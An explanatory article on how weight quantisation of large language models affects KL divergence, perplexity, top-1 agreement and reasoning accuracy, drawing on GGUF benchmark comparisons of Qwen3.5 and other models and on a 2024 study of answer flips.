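# How weight quantisation affects KL divergence, reasoning accuracy and speculative decoding in large language models

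## How weights are quantised and how the change in output is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of one, and a model's vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. To generate text, the program running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers learned during training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights. Developers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit number, in FP16 or BF16 format.

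Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits, commonly between two and eight. This slightly changes nearly every weight, and therefore the next-token probabilities. Most people who quantise language models use post-training quantisation, which means quantising a finished model without training it further.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers and companies have published hundreds of quantised files for a single 2026 model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Running a full set of benchmarks on each file takes a lot of compute, so people compare the files by a metric that takes less, often the KL divergence between the quantised model's probabilities and those of the original 16-bit model (the reference model). It is not obvious how much such a metric reveals about a model's ability to reason through a long problem, or about its use in speculative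 decoding, where a fast draft model proposes tokens for another model to check. That depends on what the rounding does to the weights and on what the metric measures.

### Why fewer bits save memory and time

Storing each weight in fewer bits saves memory. Eight billion weights at 16 bits each take about 15 GiB. The documentation for the *quantize* tool in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models on personal computers, lists Llama-3.1-8B at 14.96 GiB in 16 bits and 4.58 GiB in a popular 4-bit version named Q4_K_M. On the same machine, the 4-bit version generates 72 tokens per second, compared with 29 for the 16-bit version.

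Quantising the weights speeds up generation by reducing memory traffic. To produce one token, the processor has to read practically all the weights from memory, and it does very little arithmetic with each. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) show this for an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which can do 165 trillion operations a second but fetch only about one trillion bytes. Keeping its arithmetic units busy takes about 165 operations per byte fetched, but generating text for one user with 16-bit weights involves only about one. The card therefore spends most of its time waiting for weights, and it can read 4-bit weights four times as fast as 16-bit ones.

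Quantisation does not speed up the arithmetic itself, because the program usually converts the weights back to 16-bit numbers before multiplying. When the program reads a prompt, it processes many tokens in each pass over the weights, so memory is no longer the bottleneck. In the llama.cpp figures, Q4_K_M is slightly slower than the 16-bit original at this stage (822 tokens per second against 923).

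The notation W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations (the intermediate values that each layer computes from its input). W8A8 means 8 bits for both, which saves computation because the hardware can multiply in 8-bit arithmetic. Here, "quantised" refers only to the weights unless activations are mentioned.

### Rounding one group of weights

Take a group of weights that runs from −0.8 to 0.7. With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ codes, and the usual uniform scheme, in the form used by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, spaces them evenly with a step of

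$$s = \frac{\max - \min}{2^b - 1}.$$

The range here is 1.5 wide, so the step is 1.5/15 = 0.1 at 4 bits, 1.5/7 ≈ 0.21 at 3 bits and 1.5/3 = 0.5 at 2 bits. The program divides each weight by the step, rounds to the nearest whole number and adds a fixed offset so that the codes start at zero. To use the weight later, it subtracts the offset and multiplies by the step. A weight of 0.234 fares as follows:

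| Bits | Codes | Step | 0.234 becomes | Error | Largest error possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.034 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.020 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.25 |

The 3-bit result is closer than the 4-bit one only because 0.234 happens to lie near a multiple of 0.214, and such coincidences average out over many weights. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation, which treats the error as evenly spread over one step. The variance of the error is then $s^2/12$, and each bit removed multiplies it by about four. The variance grows somewhat faster at very low bit-widths because $2^b - 1$ falls from 15 at 4 bits to 7 at 3 bits and 3 at 2 bits. In this group it grows 4.6-fold from 4 bits to 3 and 5.4-fold from 3 bits to 2. At 2 bits, only the values −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5 remain, and every weight smaller than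 0.25 in size becomes zero.

(Some formats store the group's minimum instead of a whole-number offset. The four 2-bit levels would then be −0.8, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, and 0.234 would go to 0.2. The step is the same.)

The largest and smallest weights set the step, so one unusually large weight reduces the precision of every weight that shares its scale. Adding a weight of 3.0 to the group above increases the 4-bit step from 0.1 to 0.25. Quantisation formats therefore divide each weight matrix into small groups, each with its own scale. Liu and colleagues use groups of 128 consecutive weights. The simpler formats in GGUF, llama.cpp's file type, use blocks of 32, while its newer "K" formats divide super-blocks of 256 weights into smaller groups and quantise the scales too.

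Storing the scales adds to the file size. The GGUF format Q8_0 stores a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, which adds half a bit per weight, so an "8-bit" file uses 8.5 bits per weight. Q4_K_M uses 4.89 bits per weight on Llama-3.1-8B, partly because of its scales and partly because it keeps some weight matrices at higher precision than others. The average number of bits per weight across the whole file is a better guide to size than the format's name, because two files with "4" in their names can differ by several tenths of a bit per weight.

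### Rounding with the help of calibration data

Rounding every weight to its nearest level ignores how much each weight affects the output. An error in a weight that multiplies large activations changes the output far more than the same error in a weight that multiplies values near zero. Better methods run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find out which errors change the output most.

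GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) quantises the original weights $W$ to $\widehat{W}$ while keeping each layer's output on the calibration inputs $X$ close to the original, by minimising $\lVert WX - \widehat{W}X \rVert^2$. It rounds the weights in sequence, and after each rounding it adjusts the remaining weights to cancel as much of the error as possible. If two inputs were always equal and rounding lowered the first input's weight by 0.034, GPTQ would raise the second input's weight by about 0.034 before rounding it. On OPT-175B, an older 175-billion-parameter model, plain rounding to 3 bits raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 8.34 to about 7,300, while GPTQ held it to 8.68.

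AWQ keeps the same rounding rule but rescales the weights first. It multiplies the weights applied to large activations by a factor above one and divides those activations by the same factor, which would leave the output unchanged if there were no rounding. The group's quantisation step usually stays about the same, so the output error from rounding those weights shrinks roughly by that factor. In a 3-bit OPT-6.7B, doubling the weights in 1% of the channels reduced perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92, compared with 10.86 for the 16-bit model.

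For GGUF files, the equivalent tool is the importance matrix, or imatrix. llama.cpp runs calibration text through the model and adds up the squared activations that reach each column of weights. The quantiser then looks for scales that keep the error small where those sums are large. vLLM's *iMatrix Importance-Weighted Quantization* brings the idea to another family of tools. Its documentation gives the quantity to minimise as the sum of importance × $|Q(w) - w|^p$, where $Q(w)$ is the rounded weight.

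The result therefore depends on the sample text, but more for some methods than others. Lin and colleagues calibrated 3-bit models on medical abstracts and tested them on office emails, and vice versa. Perplexity was 0.5 to 0.6 higher for AWQ and 2.3 to 4.9 higher for GPTQ than when the calibration and test text were of the same kind. AWQ is their own method, but the result is consistent with how the two methods work. AWQ uses the text only to measure the average activation size per channel, while GPTQ fits the weights to the text in detail. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide recommends building an importance matrix from text that resembles the intended use.

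These methods are a few years old but still widely used. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) traces most of the dominant weight-rounding algorithms to the same mathematical framework as GPTQ. Some newer algorithms optimise more directly for the model's final output. In *GPTQ-2D*, Chen, Hoefler and Alistarh (2026) describe one, YAQA, that lowers the KL divergence from the original model, and they cut its running time for a 70-billion-parameter model from 8.6 days to 1.6 hours.

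### KL divergence, perplexity and top-1 agreement

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two sets of probabilities for the same next token. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the reference model gives to token $i$ and $q_i$ for the quantised model's. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 while the quantised model gives 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12. The three terms are 0.1079, −0.0673 and −0.0182, which add up to about 0.022 nats. Published figures are averages of this quantity over every position in a test text.

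The order of $p$ and $q$ matters. Swapping them changes little in this example (0.024 instead of 0.022), but if the quantised model gave the three tokens probabilities of 0.75, 0.249 and 0.001, the KL divergence from the reference would be 0.37 nats and the swapped version only 0.10. Nikolić and colleagues, like most others, average under the reference's probabilities, which heavily penalises a quantised model for nearly ruling out a token that the original would fairly often have written. The swapped version gives a heavier penalty when the quantised model gives real probability to tokens that the original nearly ruled out. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) counts the sensitivity to near-zero probabilities as a weakness of KL divergence, because such probabilities are common at extremely low bit-widths. A few positions can then dominate the average.

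Perplexity measures one model at a time. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens in a text, so a model that gave each token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. A lower perplexity is better. In the three-token example, the quantised model would score better than the original if the text continued with the second token, because it gave that token 0.28 instead of 0.20, and worse if the text continued with the first.

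Gains and losses of this kind can cancel over a long text. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared the two models' log-probabilities token by token on Wikipedia text and found that quantisation looked much like symmetric noise, which leaves the average log-probability, and therefore perplexity, unchanged. Differences can't cancel in KL divergence because every position contributes zero or more. This is the main argument for reporting it alongside perplexity.

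Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. It is easy to interpret because it is also the share of positions at which they would choose the same token under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most likely token. But it is crude, because it records only whether the top token is the same. In the three-token example, the models agree on the top token although a tenth of the probability has moved. If the reference model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40 and quantisation swapped those values, the models would disagree on the top token even though the KL divergence at that position would be only 0.0002 nats.

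The documentation for llama.cpp's *Perplexity* tool compares quantised versions of Llama 3 8B with the original. The 8-bit version's perplexity is only 0.04% higher, but its top token differs from the original's at 2.3% of positions. For Q4_K_M, the mean KL divergence is 0.031 nats and the top token differs at 8% of positions. Q4_K_M hardly changes the probability of the correct token at the median position, but it lowers that probability by at least 56 percentage points at one position in a thousand.

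### Measuring it in practice

To measure the change in output, llama.cpp first runs the 16-bit model on a text and saves its logits, the raw scores from which the probabilities are calculated, for the whole vocabulary at every position. It then runs the quantised model on the same tokens and compares the two models' outputs. For the usual test text, a set of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2, the saved file is 11 GiB for Llama 2 and 37 GiB for Llama 3, which has a much larger vocabulary. In *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, localbench keeps only each model's 40 most likely tokens at each position, reasoning that the rest carry almost no probability.

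A KL value is most informative when compared with others from the same model, text and procedure. localbench uses chats, code, tool calls and documents of up to about 30,000 tokens, and its values are higher than the 0.01 to 0.03 nats that people often quote for Q4_K_M on short stretches of Wikipedia. On the same test text, the 2-bit format Q2_K gives a KL divergence of 0.11 nats for Llama 2 7B and 0.45 for Llama 3 8B. An importance matrix reduces the Llama 3 figure to 0.33, but that matrix came from WikiText, the same collection as the test text, which probably exaggerates the improvement.

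Numerical error can distort very small KL divergences. llama.cpp saves the reference logits in a compressed form, and this alone produces a KL divergence of 0.0006 nats when the 16-bit Llama 3 is compared with itself. The 8-bit version's divergence is 0.0014 nats. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that converting logits from FP16 to the coarser BF16 before the calculation shifted the results for 8-bit models by 31% to 124%. The numerical method made almost no difference for its 3- and 4-bit models because their divergences were much larger, at 0.1 to 1 nat. Rankings among 8-bit files may therefore be unreliable unless the tester has controlled for numerical error.

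### Distance from the original and ability to reason

In the two-pass measurement, both models read the same fixed text. If the quantised model would have chosen a different token at position 50, it still reads the text's own token there before predicting position 51. When a model generates its own text, the different token stays in the text and becomes part of the input for every later prediction.

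That matters most for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which were early examples. These models write a long chain of thought (intermediate working) before they give a final answer. Liu and colleagues divide them by how they learned to do this. Some learned by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. DeepSeek, for example, made several smaller reasoning models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1. Others, such as QwQ-32B, learned through other training, typically reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

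Liu and colleagues let their models write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, and they warn that quantisation errors may accumulate over such a long sequence. As a rough illustration, a quantised model whose top token differed from the original model's at 8% of positions would differ about 800 times in 10,000 tokens. Many of those differences would be harmless, such as "so" instead of "thus", and the model may correct a real mistake later in its answer. KL divergence on fixed text cannot be used to measure how often it makes such corrections.

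Underneath this is a difference in what the measures take as their standard. KL divergence and top-1 agreement measure distance from the reference model, and so does a count of flips, the test answers that turn from right to wrong or from wrong to right after quantisation. On all of them a correction of one of the original's mistakes counts as a departure, just as a new mistake does. Accuracy measures capability against the right answers, and perplexity does so against real text. (Nikolić and colleagues group perplexity with KL divergence as a "fidelity metric", since people mostly quote it relative to the original's, but no reference model appears in its formula.)

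A quantised model that gave the same probabilities as the original in every context would also have the same accuracy, apart from random variation in sampling. When the probabilities differ, a distance measure such as KL divergence shows that the model's behaviour has changed, but not whether its answers got better or worse.

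## KL divergence from 8-bit to 2-bit versions of Qwen3.5

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is an open model from early 2026 with about 35 billion weights. Most of them belong to small feed-forward networks called experts. Each token passes through only a few experts, so a single prediction uses about three billion weights. Unsloth, which makes software for running and fine-tuning models, publishes quantised GGUF files of this model. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026) compares 29 files, 14 from Unsloth and 15 from four other publishers.

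Unsloth therefore has an interest in how the comparison comes out. The measurements themselves look sound, because a rival publisher got nearly the same numbers. AesSedai, in *Qwen3.5 35B A3B GGUF*, reports mean KL divergences within 5% of Unsloth's for the four AesSedai files in the comparison. Seven of Unsloth's own files cover the range from 8 bits to 2:

| Version | Size (GiB) | Bits per weight | Perplexity | Mean KL (nats) | 99.9th-percentile KL (nats) |
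|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_K_XL | 36.0 | 8.9 | 6.535 | 0.0026 | 0.10 |
| Q5_K_XL | 23.2 | 5.8 | 6.549 | 0.0069 | 0.24 |
| Q4_K_XL | 19.2 | 4.7 | 6.592 | 0.0137 | 0.41 |
| Q4_K_M | 18.5 | 4.6 | 6.605 | 0.0192 | 0.55 |
| Q3_K_XL | 16.1 | 4.0 | 6.725 | 0.0308 | 0.95 |
| Q2_K_XL | 12.0 | 3.0 | 7.044 | 0.0970 | 2.91 |
| IQ2_XXS | 9.1 | 2.3 | 7.716 | 0.1846 | 4.22 |

The bits per weight are estimates from AesSedai's page, which gives both size and bit count for files of the same model. Unsloth labels its sizes GB, but AesSedai's figures imply they are GiB. Q2_K_XL averages three bits per weight, despite the 2 in its name.

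The last column gives the divergence that is reached or exceeded at one position in a thousand, or about ten positions in a text of 10,000 tokens. If the reference model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.41 nats would mean that the quantised model gave that token a probability of 66%, and 4.22 nats would mean 1.5%.

Perplexity barely separates the upper half of the table. Between Q8_K_XL and Q4_K_XL it rises by less than 1%, while mean KL rises fivefold.

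### Why each bit removed should quadruple KL

For small changes there is a simple formula for KL, and it gives an idea of how fast the divergence ought to grow. Suppose quantisation changes the logit of token $i$ by $\delta_i$. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so the quantised model's probabilities are

$$q_i = \frac{p_i e^{\delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j}}.$$

Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact expression:

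$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \ln \sum_i p_i e^{\delta_i} - \sum_i p_i \delta_i.$$

When the changes are small, one can expand the exponential and the logarithm to second order. The first-order terms cancel, leaving

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_i p_i \delta_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i \delta_i\Big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta).$$

KL is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability under the reference model. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor this estimate. In the earlier three-token example, where probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 became 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12, the approximation gives 0.021 nats and the exact value is 0.022.

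Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding step. If the rounding errors are small enough that the logits change in proportion to them, every $\delta_i$ also doubles and the variance quadruples, so the KL divergence should roughly quadruple.

The formula also implies that KL divergence should be small at positions where the model is confident. With only two possible tokens, of probability $p$ and $1-p$, the variance is $p(1-p)d^2$, where $d$ is the change in the gap between their logits. If $d = 0.5$, the KL is about 0.031 nats at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.0012 at $p = 0.99$, roughly 25 times less. In every row of the table, the 99.9th percentile is 23 to 40 times the mean, which is consistent with divergence being concentrated in a minority of positions. llama.cpp's finding that its 4-bit Llama 3 hardly changed the correct token's probability at the median position is also consistent with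 this. But neither result sorts positions by the reference model's confidence, which a direct test would have to do.

### Why the measured rise is smaller

Going from Q4_K_M to Q2_K_XL removes about 1.6 bits per weight, which should multiply KL divergence by about nine, but the measured increase is fivefold, from 0.0192 to 0.097. The rule is far less accurate at higher bit widths. Q5_K_XL has 3.2 fewer bits per weight than Q8_K_XL and should have about 80 times its KL divergence, but it has less than three times as much.

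At the high-precision end, the likely explanation is a floor under the measurement. AesSedai's plain 8-bit file still has a KL of 0.0045, only a quarter less than a 6.1-bit file's 0.0061. The same thing happens in other models:

- Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* lists values of 0.0271 for a 6-bit file of that newer model and 0.0266 for an 8-bit one.
- In *Measuring model quantisation quality with KL divergence* (2026), an independent test of Qwen3.6-27B in a different file format, the 8-bit version's mean KL was about 0.014. The 4-bit version's was about eight times that, where the rule predicts 256 times.
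- QuantPasture (2026), in *MiniMax M2.7 GGUF*, reports an increase from 0.030 at 8.5 bits per weight to 0.283 at 2.9, which is ninefold over more than five bits.

Something other than the size of the rounding step must set the floor on KL divergence. One possible cause is numerical error, as in llama.cpp's comparison of the 16-bit Llama 3 with itself. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny change can also grow by sending a token to a different expert. Expert routing can't be the only cause, though, because Qwen3.6-27B has no experts.

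The floor explains little of the shortfall between Q4_K_M and Q2_K_XL, since subtracting the 8-bit value of 0.0026 nats from both only raises the observed ratio from 5.1 to 5.7. The way publishers build the files probably matters more, because they take most of the bits from matrices that tolerate lower precision. AesSedai's Q4_K_M file keeps most of the smaller matrices at 8 bits and the experts at 4 to 5. The IQ3_S file cuts the experts to between 2 and 3 bits but everything else only to 6. From the first file to the second, the average falls by 1.9 bits per weight and KL divergence rises 6.3-fold, whereas cutting every matrix equally should have raised it about 14-fold.

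Low-bit files also tend to use a better rounding method than the evenly spaced grid on which the fourfold rule is based. Formats whose names begin with "IQ" replace each group of weights with an entry from a fixed codebook. According to Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, the IQ1_S codebook has 2,048 entries, each selected by an 11-bit index.

Finally, the approximation is inaccurate when the logit changes are large, because the exact KL eventually grows in proportion to the changes instead of their square. In the earlier example, where a token's probability fell from 0.10 to 0.001, the approximation gives 1.0 nat, but the exact value is 0.37. It can also underestimate KL when an unlikely token becomes much more likely. At positions with divergences of 3 or 4 nats, the changes are far too large for the approximation to be accurate.

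Gemma 3 27B, an older model without experts, is a fairer test of the rule. Unsloth's table lists a KL of 0.0237 for its Q4_K_XL file and 0.0806 for its Q3_K_XL file, which is smaller by about 0.92 bits per weight. The rule predicts a 3.6-fold increase in KL, and the actual increase is 3.4-fold. So the variance argument works reasonably well between about 3 and 5 bits when a publisher lowers precision fairly evenly, but it predicts poorly above 5 bits.

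### Which weights need the bits

If the errors from different matrices are roughly independent, their variances add, and each matrix contributes separately to KL. A publisher who wants a smaller file should then reduce the precision of the matrices where each gigabyte saved adds the least KL. To identify them, Unsloth tested 121 configurations of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, varying the precision of each type of matrix and recording the 99.9th-percentile KL.

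Each expert contains three matrices, which llama.cpp calls "up", "gate" and "down". The up and gate matrices generally tolerated 3 bits, and the down matrices were slightly more sensitive. Quantising to 2 bits did more damage. Since the experts make up most of the file, Unsloth considered about 3 bits for all three types the best compromise.

The attention matrices and the output matrix of the model's Mamba-style layers were much more sensitive to quantisation. These layers keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Quantising their output matrix to 2 bits raised the tail KL dramatically and saved almost no space. An importance matrix reversed much of that increase, but the output matrix is so small that there is little reason to quantise it heavily.

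The number format mattered as well as the number of bits. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, uses 4.25 bits per weight, while llama.cpp's Q4_K uses 4.5. MXFP4 did much worse than Q4_K on several attention and Mamba matrices. Unsloth's file that uses MXFP4 for the experts is 18.2 GiB and has a mean KL of 0.0272. Unsloth's Q4_K_M file is 2% larger and has a mean KL of 0.0192.

This finding came out of an argument about a faulty file, Unsloth's first Q4_K_XL version, released a few days earlier. Commenters on Hacker News said it was noticeably worse than other 4-bit files because it used MXFP4 in matrices that needed a better format. An Unsloth developer replied that only that file was affected and that its perplexity was slightly higher. The company replaced it and stopped using MXFP4 in its mixed 2-, 3- and 4-bit files. Comparing files of similar size on a distance measure such as KL divergence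 is a good way to catch these mistakes, though it is a poor guide to how much they degrade the model in use.

In March 2026, Unsloth changed its method again to reduce the maximum KL, the divergence at the worst position in the test text. Q4_K_XL's maximum fell from 5.9 to 2.9 nats, though its file grew by 8%. The maximum is erratic because it depends on one token. Before the update, Q4_K_XL had a higher maximum than the 3-bit Q3_K_XL, even though Q3_K_XL's mean KL was more than twice as large.

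Because publishers make these choices differently, two files with the same name and almost the same size can differ a lot. Unsloth compares its own IQ3_XXS file with one by the publisher bartowski:

| IQ3_XXS file | Size (GiB) | Perplexity | Mean KL | 99.9th-percentile KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | 13.12 | 6.783 | 0.0501 | 1.53 |
| bartowski | 12.94 | 7.094 | 0.0851 | 2.16 |

The extra 0.18 GiB adds about 0.04 bits per weight, which should change KL by about 6%, but bartowski's KL is 70% higher. Differences in bit placement and calibration text could each explain part of the gap, and their effects can't be separated in this comparison.

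Other publishers' files sometimes have a lower KL than Unsloth's at a similar size. In Unsloth's own table, AesSedai's Q4_K_M has a KL of 0.0096, half that of the other two publishers' Q4_K_M files, but is one or two GiB larger. It is also closer to the original than bartowski's Q5_K_M (0.0106), which is 2.5 GiB larger. Files of similar size can therefore differ in KL by a factor of nearly two.

### When the calibration text resembles the test text

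An importance matrix shifts rounding error from the weight columns that the calibration text uses heavily to the others. If the test text uses the same columns heavily, the measured KL divergence will not reflect much of that error. The error would still affect a chat or a program that relies on the other columns.

Unsloth argues that this happens routinely. Most people test GGUF files on Wikipedia text in windows of 512 tokens, and many importance matrices come from text that includes Wikipedia-like passages of the same length. Unsloth calibrates on long chats and tool calls instead, and says that its files sometimes have higher perplexity for this reason. The argument excuses some of Unsloth's worse scores, but the mechanism is real. Lin and colleagues' experiment with medical abstracts and emails showed the same dependence on calibration text.

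One way to control for the overlap is to give both sides the same advantage. Unsloth did this in its older Gemma 3 comparison, where it calibrated both its files and the standard ones on public mixtures that contain some Wikipedia text, instead of using its own text. Its 4-bit file was 1.5% larger than the standard one, and its KL was only 5% lower (0.0237 against 0.0249). By the fourfold rule, that much extra space should have reduced KL by about 10%, so there is no sign that the better placement of bits achieved anything beyond the larger size.

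Testing on text outside the calibration set is a better control. Unsloth did this for Dynamic 3.0, the next version of its method, using WikiText and code. KL divergence fell for the smaller files but not much for the larger ones, and Unsloth kept using its previous method for those.

Even without any overlap, the choice of test text can change KL several-fold. Unsloth measured one 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, in Nvidia's NVFP4 format, on several kinds of text:

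| Text | Mean KL | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.016 | 93.6% |
| Code | 0.026 | 96.7% |
| Chat | 0.058 | 92.2% |

Code has the highest agreement of the three but not the lowest KL. This may be because most tokens in code are nearly certain, so the two models agree on them, while the predictions for the few uncertain ones change a good deal. Text length also affects KL. In *Measuring model quantisation quality with KL divergence*, the 8-bit Qwen3.6-27B had a KL of 0.0016 on short prompts, about a ninth of its value on the fuller test.

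### A disagreement with benchmarks on MiniMax-M2.5

Unsloth's strongest case against relying on KL comes from a different model, MiniMax-M2.5. Unsloth compared its 2-bit file, IQ2_XXS, with AesSedai's IQ3_S, which is 11 GB larger. AesSedai's file was closer to the original model by both KL and perplexity, but Unsloth's did better on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

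Unsloth lists perplexities of 0.3552 for its own file and 0.2441 for AesSedai's, with KL divergences of 9.0338 and 8.2849. The labels must be swapped, because no token can have a probability above 1 and so perplexity can't be less than 1. QuantPasture, in *MiniMax M2.5 GGUF*, also lists the larger file with a perplexity of 8.2849 and a KL divergence of 0.2441. The KL divergence is therefore 0.355 nats for Unsloth's file and 0.244 for AesSedai's. Both are large, well above that of any Unsloth file in the Qwen3.5 table.

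The benchmark results come from Benjamin Marie, who writes the newsletter The Kaitchup. Unsloth says the test covered 750 prompts. The Kaitchup's *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations* lists 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, 100 each from LiveCodeBench and Math-500, and 50 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Full benchmarks were impractical, it explains, because each file took 10 to 20 hours even on a subset. A score between 20% and 80% has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points on 100 problems and about 2 points on 500. Chance could produce a moderate gap on LiveCodeBench's programming problems, but it is less likely to explain the same ordering on both benchmarks.

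Calibration text may also have played a part. If AesSedai's importance matrix came from text closer to the test text, its KL would look better than its performance on programming problems. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect. It does show that a KL advantage of about 30% doesn't guarantee better answers, at least between two heavily quantised files from different publishers. It provides little evidence about larger gaps, or about files that one publisher makes by the same recipe at different sizes. Unsloth still regards KL and perplexity as a "rough signal" and decided after this case to publish both for every file.

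More generally, The Kaitchup complains that differences in KL are very hard to interpret. If one file has a KL of 0.24 and another 0.36, a reader still can't tell how many more problems the second will get wrong.

### Agreement over 32 tokens

Unsloth introduced a text-generation test, Divergence-300, for its Qwen3.8-27B files. It uses 300 prompts that Unsloth kept out of its calibration text. The prompts come from programming-agent benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, mathematics competitions, long documents, and text in non-Latin scripts. The original BF16 model and each quantised version continue every prompt for 32 tokens, always selecting the most likely token, and the score measures how well the two continuations agree.

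Divergence-300 scores fall much faster than single-token (top-1) agreement. Unsloth's 2-bit Q2_K_XL file scores about 25%, and the next smaller version, IQ2_S, scores below 8–10%. In its advice on 1-bit files, Unsloth compares a Divergence-300 score of 8% with a top-1 agreement of 77%.

What a score of 8% means depends on what the test counts, and Unsloth's description leaves two readings open. The score may be the share of prompts for which all 32 tokens match. In that case 8% corresponds to an average agreement of about 92% per token, since $0.92^{32}$ is about 0.07, and 25% corresponds to about 96%. Or it may be the average share of the 32 tokens that the quantised model writes before its first departure from the original. Then 8% means that the continuations part after between two and three tokens, which corresponds to about 72% agreement per token. (Counting matches position by position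 would give a similar result, because two texts seldom line up again once they have parted.)

The second reading fits the reported top-1 agreement of 77% quite well. If each token independently had a 77% chance of matching, the quantised model would write on average about 10% of the 32 tokens before its first mismatch, and it would match all 32 on about one prompt in 4,000. But the first reading remains possible. A model's own most likely continuation is usually more predictable than ordinary text, which would raise the agreement per token, and mismatches may cluster in the harder prompts.

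On either reading, the score measures distance from the original model, not the share of correct answers. If the quantised model opens with "First" where the original has "To", it can lose nearly all the credit for that prompt and still solve the problem. The test improves on top-1 agreement by making the quantised model continue from its own tokens, as it would in use, but 32 tokens cover only the opening of a long chain of thought. An Unsloth developer on Hacker News mentioned a later version that uses 512 tokens.

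Other commenters there debated whether one could skip such tests and calculate the damage from a single-token error rate. One multiplied a 1% error over 10,000 tokens and got an accumulated error of 2,000,000%. Another objected that once the quantised model's output diverges from the original's, the original's next token is no longer a standard for judging it, and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes. This objection is right, and it also applies to calculations based on mean KL.

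Unsloth links the drop below Q2_K_XL to practical failures. It warns that versions of Qwen3.8-27B smaller than this often loop, return empty answers or fail to call tools, and recommends them only for short factual questions. The same limit does not apply to every model at these bit-widths. Unsloth reports that a 1-bit version of the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 68.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which requires long sequences of tool calls.

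## The 2024 study of answers that change while accuracy stays level

The case for judging quantised language models by KL divergence comes largely from *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, which Abhinav Dutta and three colleagues at Microsoft Research in Bangalore published in 2024. People usually defended a quantised model by showing that its benchmark scores had hardly changed, and Dutta's team checked whether its individual answers had changed. The models they tested are now old, and none is a reasoning model. Most are chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and of Yi, a Chinese family with 6 and 34 billion.

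The six quantisation schemes were GPTQ at 8 and 4 bits, AWQ at 4 bits, the 8-bit and 4-bit modes of the bitsandbytes library, and SmoothQuant, which stores both weights and activations in 8 bits. In the seven main tasks, a model chooses an answer or completes a passage. The best known is MMLU, with about 14,000 four-option questions on school and university subjects. Dutta and colleagues compared each answer with the original model's and counted the flips. They did not count changes from one wrong option to another, which would have raised the multiple-choice totals by 20% to 40%.

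The quantised models' accuracy mostly stayed within two points of the original models', and usually within one, but as many as 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only 8-bit GPTQ caused few flips, with 1.4% or less on MMLU. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems solved step by step, between 12% and 32% of answers flipped for three large models under the two bitsandbytes schemes. The 8-bit version of Cohere's Command R+ had the same accuracy as the original, 69.5%, even though 6.2% of the problems had gone from right to wrong and another 6.2% from wrong to right.

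But the models with the highest flip rates also lost accuracy. The 4-bit Command R+ had 31.7% flips and lost 19 points. The 13.6% flip rate came from a SmoothQuant version of Llama-2-7B that lost 2.4 points on MMLU, more than any other chat model in the comparison. The accuracy tables omit SmoothQuant on the Yi models, but a separate table shows that it changed 36% of Yi-34B's right answers on MMLU and 55% of its wrong ones. Even if every changed wrong answer had become right, accuracy would have fallen by 13 points.

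### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

Changing a model's answers at random should lower its accuracy. The original model usually has more right answers than wrong ones, so random changes would affect more right answers, and every right answer that changes becomes wrong. A wrong answer to a four-option question can change to any of three other options, only one of which is right.

Dutta and colleagues explain the near-balance by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Rounding shifts the probabilities slightly, which can swap two options only if they were already close. Llama-2-70B's average margin on MMLU was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers should change more often. As expected, the 4-bit bitsandbytes version changed 13.2% of the original's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones.

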